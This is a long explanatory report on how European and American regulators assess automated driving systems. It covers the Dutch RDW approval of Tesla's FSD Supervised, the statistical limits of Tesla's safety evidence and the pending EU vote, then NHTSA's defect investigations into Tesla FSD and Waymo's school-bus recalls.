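UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for driver assistance systems, and Tesla's FSD doesn't meet all of them. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says manufacturers can already sell systems that steer while the driver holds the wheel, and hands-off systems for motorways. FSD also works hands-off on other roads, and it can match its speed to the surrounding traffic when it can't reliably determine the speed limit.

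Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must do three things:

1. Explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules.
2. Describe its effects on safety, and the measures that keep it at least as safe as the waived requirements would.
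3. Present test results that prove this.

Under the second condition, RDW had to find that the car and its driver are at least as safe without the waived requirements as with them. For the hands-off exemption, this roughly means that a driver watched by a camera is as safe as one holding the wheel. RDW didn't have to show that the network drives as well as a careful human or that it could drive alone.

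An approval under Article 39 is at first provisional and valid only in the country that granted it. Authorities in other EU countries can accept it by writing to the approving authority, without repeating the tests. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia all accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). By early December about a dozen countries allowed the system. For it to become legal throughout the EU, the European Commission has to authorise the exemption after a vote by the member states.

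### Who produced the evidence

RDW gave its fullest public account in June, in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Some of the figures in press reports don't appear there or in its April notice:

| Evidence | Who produced it | Amount | Does RDW give this figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on European roads with FSD | Tesla | 1.6 million km | No, it gives 1.8 million |
| Ride-alongs | Tesla | 13,000 | No |
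| Track tests | Tesla | 4,500 | No |
| Test runs | RDW | More than 1,000 | Yes |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | RDW | More than 3,000 hours | Yes |
| Comparison with recent Teslas without FSD | Tesla, with checks by RDW | No result published | Not applicable |

RDW mentions the 1.8 million kilometres in its description of its own tests, but its staff can't have driven them all, because covering that distance in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. Most of the distance must therefore come from Tesla's test cars. The higher figure may be a later count.

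RDW also tested the system itself, using its own equipment in busy city traffic, on many types of road and in extreme weather. It checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. But RDW hasn't published how many of its test runs the car failed, what counted as a failure or how the comparison with other Teslas turned out.

Tesla and RDW must have based that comparison on something more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking, and assumed that it indicates crash risk. At the US rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes in 1.8 million kilometres, which is too few to tell whether one group of cars is safer.

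It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the approved software. RDW approved version 2026.3.6 after about 18 months of testing, and Tesla presumably changed the network during that time.

### What the kilometres can show

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. The table applies the rule of three to this distance and to the test driving, and compares the results with the US death rate of 6.8 per billion kilometres from the RAND study. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so a Dutch benchmark would be lower and harder to meet.

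| Distance without an event | 95% bound per billion km | Multiple of the US death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km (test driving) | 1,667 | 246 |
| 24 million km (Dutch owners) | 125 | 18 |
| 443 million km | 6.8 | 1 |

Even if nobody died in either period, the test driving can't rule out a death rate 200 times the American rate, and the owners' driving can't rule out one 15 times the American rate. At the pace of those first two months, the Dutch fleet would need almost three and a half years to reach 443 million kilometres, and Tesla would have replaced the network many times by then.

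RDW doesn't define "relevant incidents" in its explanation, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the fleet record. If the term includes injuries, the record could support a claim about them. At the US rates in the RAND study, human drivers would have about 28 reported crashes and 11 or 12 injuries in 24 million kilometres, so having none would be very strong evidence that the supervised cars crash less. It would also be surprising, because other drivers would have had to avoid hitting any of the 40,000 Teslas for two months. More likely, RDW leaves out ordinary collisions, or those it doesn't attribute to the system.

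In late November RDW said it still hadn't had to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). That is reassuring about frequent, serious faults, because RDW would probably have noticed by now if the system often drove through red lights in front of other cars and drivers often failed to stop it.

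### What the driver contributes

RDW's safety conclusion explicitly depends on the human driver. In April, RDW wrote that continuous monitoring of the driver makes FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it gave the same reason for a weaker claim, that FSD is "at least as safe". Neither statement is about how well the network would drive by itself.

The clean record on Dutch roads can't fill that gap, because it doesn't include the mistakes that drivers corrected. Having no relevant incidents in 24 million kilometres is compatible with a rate of up to one per 8 million kilometres. If drivers catch 99% of the network's dangerous mistakes, the network could be making one every 80,000 kilometres. At that rate, the Dutch fleet would have four or five incidents a day without supervision. If drivers catch 99.9%, the network could be making ten times as many mistakes with the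 same record.

RDW hasn't published how often drivers took over. It didn't need those figures for this approval, because the law required the car and driver to be assessed together. Tesla would need a separate argument for driverless use and couldn't simply resubmit the data from the same kilometres.

The driver's contribution may also shrink as owners become complacent. In the United States, NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners who were asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, though the videos don't show how common this is. Popa writes that owners have defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. RDW says the European software differs from the American version, but European drivers are presumably just as tempted to look away.

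### Nine questions about the approval

ETSC, the transport safety council, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. Its letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), challenges RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC cites IIHS research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. EU law already requires automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping technology in new cars, so ETSC wants evidence that FSD improves safety beyond what those systems already provide.

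RDW may have replied privately. Its April notice and June explanation answer the nine questions only in part:

| What ETSC asked | What RDW has made public |
|---|---|
| What shows a benefit beyond the mandatory safety systems? | It compared FSD with recent Teslas without it, but gives no results |
| How does the car judge that hands are available, for example if the driver holds a phone? | Sensors check this |
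| How well does monitoring work, and how does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | No figures |
| Did tests take place in other EU countries? | The driving data come from Europe |
| Which version of Regulation 171 did RDW apply? | Its tests followed European regulations |
| How does RDW monitor the system in service? | Tesla reports monthly instead of annually |
| How did RDW deal with US investigations into red lights and camera warnings? | The US and European versions are not comparable |
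| Did RDW test the system at night? | It tested under a wide range of conditions |
| How did RDW assess overreliance during weeks or months of use? | The car monitors the driver strictly |

The question of reaction times matters most for the legal test. Suppose FSD steers towards a cyclist at 50 km/h, and a driver with hands on the wheel corrects it in one second while a driver with hands in their lap takes 1.3 seconds. The car travels another 4 metres before the second driver acts. These delays are invented, and RDW would need measured ones to decide whether hands-off driving is as safe as driving under the rule it replaces. Camera monitoring could make up for the delay by keeping drivers more alert, and RDW could measure that too.

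RDW's point about software versions is reasonable, since a fault in the American version may not exist in the European one. For the same reason, the American crash statistics that Tesla gave RDW are poor evidence for the European system. RDW said that it had done independent tests and that Tesla had not misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

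ETSC has since widened its criticism. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that the system must both add a benefit and avoid creating new risks, and that no public evidence shows it does either. The letter points to videos from Dutch roads, which show that particular mistakes happen but not how often. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* adds that Europe has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently. If a Dutch Tesla with FSD switched on killed someone, no such European body would investigate and publish what the system had done.

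### Tesla's European study and its emails

In October Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. It also examined an "evidence dashboard" of safety research that Tesla said it had shared with EU authorities in April. Claims Journal ran the article as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

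Tesla's European study compares cars that its own engineers drove with FSD to all Teslas that ordinary owners drove in Europe. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla compared driving behaviour, including honking, indicator use, hard braking, fast acceleration and sharp cornering.

Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the method for Reuters and found that it provides no evidence for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes. They accept hard braking as a better proxy than honking or indicator use, though its relation to crash rates isn't well established either. Indicator use is a weak measure because a network that signals before every lane change will score better than human owners even if it fails to detect pedestrians.

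The choice of drivers is also a problem, because trained engineers know where the system tends to fail and may drive more smoothly than owners even with it off. Tesla could have separated the system's effect from the drivers' by having the same engineers drive the same routes with FSD on and off. Any difference would then come from the system, though the comparison still wouldn't show how owners behave.

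RDW may not have relied on this study. It describes a comparison with the most recent Teslas, whereas the study Reuters examined used all Teslas, and it didn't comment on Tesla's European data. RDW says experts reviewed the statistics, but they could have confirmed every calculation and still accepted a comparison that favours FSD. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the comparison.

In the emails, Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to make its examination less intensive, and it had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. RDW's staff often replied in a conciliatory tone and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles told Reuters that this made them doubt RDW's impartiality. RDW responded that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and that contact with them is "a routine part of the assessment process". Tesla did not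 answer Reuters' detailed questions.

Contact of this kind is hard to avoid, because an authority needs the manufacturer's help to test a complicated system. Tesla also applied public pressure in November 2025 by telling its drivers to thank RDW for a schedule that aimed at a decision in February. RDW asked people to stop contacting it and said their messages would not affect the schedule. The decision came in April, later than Tesla wanted. The emails make it harder to accept RDW's conclusion without seeing the evidence, though they don't prove that RDW approved an unsafe system.

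### The confidential file

Popa reports that the safety assessment has been confidential since 2024, when Tesla requested confidentiality. RDW says it can't always share the substance because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping secret how its network works and perhaps how it trains the network.

Other authorities can review more of the evidence than the public can, because Article 39 requires the approving authority to send the Commission and every other member state a file with the safety measures, test descriptions and results. However, the countries that accepted the certificate without doing their own tests still relied on the Dutch tests.

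RDW could publish much of what critics are asking for without exposing the network's design or helping a competitor build a similar system. The number of failed test runs, the result of the comparison with other Teslas and a definition of "relevant incident" would let outsiders judge how strong the evidence is.

### A new name and a lower speed margin

The approved system let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the limit. On 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD), for the car's display and manual. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and that warnings about inattention come earlier.

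The speed margin makes a large difference to the pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. In a 50 km/h zone, with half a second to respond and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Margin above the limit | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 km/h | 19 m | No impact |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 22 m | 21 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 38 m | 60 km/h |

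In April, RDW had judged the system safe enough with the 50% margin. The later reduction of that margin followed pressure from France, Germany and other countries whose votes Tesla needs, and RDW published no new test result that prompted it. The reduction is probably the clearest safety improvement in the process, and it didn't require anyone to understand how the network works.

RDW found that the changes had no adverse or unexpected effects and that the existing approval could stand, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). That finding is easy to accept for a speed cap, which engineers can check directly, but it would be much harder to accept for a new network. Elon Musk has said that version 15 of FSD will use a model with ten times as many parameters. RDW did not explain in its April notice or June account how much testing it would repeat if Tesla brought that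 version to Europe.

### The EU vote

The member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. RDW presented its case there on 5 May, and officials from Nordic countries questioned the system's speeding, its behaviour in winter and its name, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. The committee didn't vote then but planned a second discussion for 30 June, and Traficom expected a vote in October. The Commission has since moved the meeting to 15 December, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a vote that day as possible but not certain.

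Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The countries that have accepted the Dutch approval are mostly small, so the large ones matter most:

- **France** will vote in favour, its transport minister said on 4 December. In Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), the ministry says it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.
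- **Germany** had said it would support approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%, and Tesla has now done both.
- **Italy** approved the system nationally in November, according to Chen (2026), in *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*.

These three countries have just under half of the EU's population, so Tesla still needs the support of several others. In June, Sweden indicated that it might oppose approval because of how the system handles speed limits.

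The system may also change again before the vote. Jakobi reports that the Commission is drafting a decision and that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved thinks further technical changes are necessary. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

A failed vote wouldn't necessarily take the system off the road. RDW said in 2025 that its approval would remain valid in the Netherlands without a majority, whereas Reuters now reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. The regulation seems to allow both outcomes. Under Article 83 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), if the committee has no majority for or against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it. The provisional approvals would then presumably continue. If the Commission formally refuses the exemption, which also requires the committee procedure, the Dutch approval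 ends six months later.

A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 would then require the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171 so that the ordinary rules cover the new technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that this turns a decision about one product into policy for all of Europe, in closed meetings where outside groups can't ask questions. Once the UN had changed the regulation, another carmaker could apply for approval of hands-off driving in cities without an exemption or an EU vote.

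## How the United States regulates after deployment

In the Netherlands, Tesla had to convince RDW before owners could switch FSD on. In the United States, Tesla released FSD without asking the federal government, and Waymo began driverless service without federal approval of its software. Some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars. The federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after deployment, when crash reports, complaints or news stories suggest that a system is dangerous.

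### Standards for vehicles, not for driving

Under self-certification, carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA doesn't approve models before sale, but it can buy a car afterwards and test it. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective, so that two people who run the same test get the same result. Brakes suit this kind of test. For example, one test in the brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.

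None of the standards measures how well a system drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will drive. It kept the stopping-distance requirements but called whether the car brakes at the right moment "an independent question", according to a review by the law firm Covington (2026). A car can therefore meet the braking standard even if its software fails to brake for a pedestrian. The closest exception is a 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which includes track tests with dummy pedestrians. It covers last-second braking in a few set situations, not ordinary driving.

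Much of NHTSA's rulemaking on automated cars concerns standards written for human drivers. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) reports that its researchers reviewed 81 of them. For example, this year's proposals would exempt cars without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers and the gear display.

Until such changes take effect, a company that wants to sell rides in a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption, and NHTSA generally has to find that the car would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car needs no such review before it carries paying passengers, because the requirement depends on the car's controls, not on its driving software.

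NHTSA plans a rule on how automated systems drive. The Office of Management and Budget lists a rulemaking in which NHTSA would ask how to assess these systems and eventually choose driving skills to test. The tests would have to be objective, practicable and repeatable. Repeatability is difficult with a learned policy because identical runs can end differently, so the manufacturer and NHTSA could both test it correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

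### Crash reports without miles

NHTSA's main source of information is the Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The order covers dozens of companies and applies to crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report any such crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For automated driving systems, they must also report less serious crashes.

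In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. For automated systems, minor crashes must be reported only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. In May 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting rules for three years with these lighter requirements. It argues that the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus the reports on safety-critical information.

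The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates unless a company volunteers the figure, as Waymo does. The crash counts also depend on how a company learns of crashes. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to call, even if its system is no worse.

The reports are still useful for finding patterns. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after reading its crash reports and watching video of several incidents in Texas. According to Covington, NHTSA described the crashes in terms of the system's "competence" at changing lanes and responding to other vehicles and obstacles. So NHTSA does assess driving competence, but only after crashes have occurred.

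### When a mistake becomes a defect

A manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect, even if they meet every standard. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis. If the office finds a defect and the company refuses a recall, a panel considers whether to force one (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*). A recall for driving software is usually an over-the-air update.

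In 1975, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about General Motors truck wheels that the government can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause. This helps NHTSA regulate end-to-end driving systems, since even the developer may not know why the network failed.

Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for a driving network than for a wheel, which has obviously failed if it cracks. A network has no written requirement for each situation, and every driver makes mistakes. To count as a failure, a mistake must also pose an unreasonable risk. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

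### Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports under the Standing General Order. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

The defect alleged in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase of the investigation, is that the car failed to detect that its cameras could no longer see well enough and failed to warn the driver appropriately. Failing to see another vehicle is not the alleged defect. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to cover for such mistakes. NHTSA can investigate this detection and warning function without knowing how the rest of the network makes decisions.

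To show that this is a safety defect in the cars now on the road, NHTSA has to establish several things:

| What NHTSA has to establish | Evidence by March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common conditions impaired the cameras | Glare and airborne particles, in the crashes it reviewed |
| The car gave no useful warning | Nothing until immediately before impact |
| The missing warning mattered | In further crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it |
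| The failures are more than isolated events | Nine crashes, with six more incidents under review |
| Tesla's update doesn't solve the problem | Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes |

The timing of the warning can determine whether the driver stops in time. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 3.2 seconds, so the driver needs at least that much warning to stop for a stationary vehicle. A driver who has been looking away would need longer.

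Even a driver who is watching the road may need a warning about fog or glare, because a camera may lose the road while a person can still see it, and the driver then has no reason to suspect a problem. NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla's advertising made drivers too confident. In its questions to the company, the agency lists 15 public statements, including a post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

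Tesla stopped using radar in new cars from mid-2021 and developed the warning system during that change. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

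The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Owners' complaints were no help either, as a comparison with NHTSA's other FSD investigation shows:

| Source of the incidents | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
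| Complaints to NHTSA | 0 | 44 |
| Information from Tesla | 2 | 0 |
| Crash reports under the order, and news media | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 58 |

Drivers are much less likely to notice a missing warning than their car running a red light, so the count of visibility failures depends almost entirely on Tesla's records. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that a separate federal inquiry covers Tesla's crash reporting.

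### Questions for a learned system

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), many of them concern how Tesla trained and tested two versions of the warning system. Tesla has to provide:

- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the system
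- counts of correct warnings, false warnings and missed conditions
- the threshold above which the system acts, and the reasons for any change to it
- its definition of "regressions", a term it often uses when it measures performance
- monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode

The threshold and the error counts are the most informative items, because a developer can reduce missed conditions by accepting more false warnings. Suppose Tesla tested a warning network on 1,000 clips in which glare hides the car ahead and 100,000 ordinary clips, with these invented results:

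| Threshold | Dangerous clips missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 3,000 | 76% |

The lower threshold misses far fewer dangerous clips, but three out of four warnings would be false, and drivers would soon ignore them. No federal standard specifies which setting is acceptable, so NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking, and why it changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

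The number of training examples is weaker evidence, because a network can learn a spurious correlation even from thousands of foggy images. The error counts avoid this problem only if the test clips resemble the conditions in which cars crash.

Tesla faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million, if it doesn't fully answer NHTSA's information requests. In August, NHTSA gave it six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers to the requests for mileage and training data were still due on 12 August. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a finding.

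### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second FSD investigation began on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. In other incidents, cars turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

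Running a red light would be enough to show a serious fault in a driverless car. But an FSD driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws, so NHTSA is focusing on whether the car acts so unexpectedly that the driver can't supervise it. Some cars apparently stopped at a red light and then drove off while it was still red. A driver who sees the car stop correctly has little reason to keep a foot over the brake.

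Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators could reproduce the fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't explain how. Correcting the map data for that intersection wouldn't help at others. Retraining the network might, but testing in Joppa couldn't show whether it did.

By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the violation and assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla must also provide the miles driven with FSD on and off, which would let NHTSA calculate a rate, though Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep the figures confidential. The latest public step came in February, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*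 (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to respond.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

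Waymo found a cause within weeks. Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, after which the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus and should move on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

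This is an example of an update that changes one ability and damages another. The feature for priority vehicles had caused no known problem until the prediction method changed. Waymo could trace the fault because its system still has recognisable components for prediction and planning. The developer of a single network might have found only that the new version passed more school buses than the old one.

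Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It filed the recall afterwards, on 10 December. The company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

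Austin's school district counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing school buses, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the remote assistant made the error.

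On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks, and at that rate Waymo would have had more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. The comparison assumes that police and school districts still catch and cite the cars as often as before. It also suggests that changes made after the recall, rather than the recall itself, solved most of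 the problem.

Waymo has issued two more recalls in 2026, one because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads and the other because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, including its acknowledgement of the construction-zone recall, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and on freeways while it developed the software fixes. These restrictions, like the lower speed margin for FSD in Europe, are the most dependable kind of remedy for a learned policy because they are easy to check.

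### Where policy is moving

NHTSA last published comprehensive guidance on automated driving in 2017. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for a replacement, with proposed chapters on safety cases and validation. According to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, NHTSA plans to release draft chapters one at a time, take comments and combine the chapters into a final document. Companies are not legally required to follow guidance.

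In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed under President Biden that would have placed participating companies under closer oversight. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety advocates considered a voluntary programme too weak. The administration is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

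The research behind such requirements is at an early stage. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still studying how to select test scenarios objectively and how to use simulation, and was finishing "introductory" research on AI techniques and their validation. It also wants to evaluate the perception, planning and control parts of automated driving both separately and together, but an end-to-end policy can only be evaluated as a whole.

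The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require developers of automated vehicles to have a safety case, allow them to remove manual controls, and direct NHTSA to write safety rules for the vehicles. A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set federal safety requirements for automated trucks. A House committee approved it in late May, but neither bill had become law when Covington reviewed them in the summer. Requiring a safety case would make developers write down their reasoning before release, but the requirement's value would depend on whether NHTSA has the staff to read the cases and the power to reject them.

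The United States also voted for the UN's global technical regulation in June, but the vote does not make it American law. Under NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text. A signatory that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing. NHTSA received more than 60 comments before the vote, and Covington describes them as generally supportive. They include *Comments to NHTSA on UN Global Technical Regulation on ADS* (2026) from Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association.

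Adopting the text would be difficult even with that support, because American standards have to be objective and two careful assessors may disagree about whether a safety case leaves an unreasonable risk. NHTSA would need to turn much of the regulation into repeatable tests or ask Congress for a different kind of authority.

### Who carries the risk

The best argument for the American approach is that deployment produces the most convincing evidence about a driving system. If NHTSA had demanded statistical proof of a low death rate before launch, Waymo could not have provided it, and its record of far fewer injury crashes would not exist. Investigators also study real failures, including ones nobody would have listed as test scenarios. For example, a test team might well have checked that a car stops for a school bus but not that it stays stopped.

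NHTSA can find a fault only after people have been exposed to it. Suppose a fault causes one crash per 10 million miles. At two million miles a week, a fleet like Waymo's would have such a crash every five weeks on average, and investigators could see a pattern within months. A fleet of 50 cars driving 100 miles a day each would have one about every five and a half years. Investigators therefore find faults fastest in the largest fleets, where faults can also hurt the most people, including pedestrians and schoolchildren who never agreed to take part.

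Investigations are also slow compared with software development. Three years after the fatal crash in the visibility case, NHTSA still hasn't decided whether the warning system is defective, and Tesla has released many new versions of FSD since. Waymo's recall was much faster, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses for months.

A recall deals with a failure that someone has already identified. It doesn't require the company to look for related failures, and retraining the system can introduce new ones. NHTSA could reduce the risk without approving each system in advance. It could require companies to report mileage along with crashes, so that investigators can spot an unusual crash rate without first having to ask for the data. It could also make companies restrict where and when a system drives as soon as a serious fault appears, as Waymo did for floods and freeways, and keep the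 restriction until tests support the fix.
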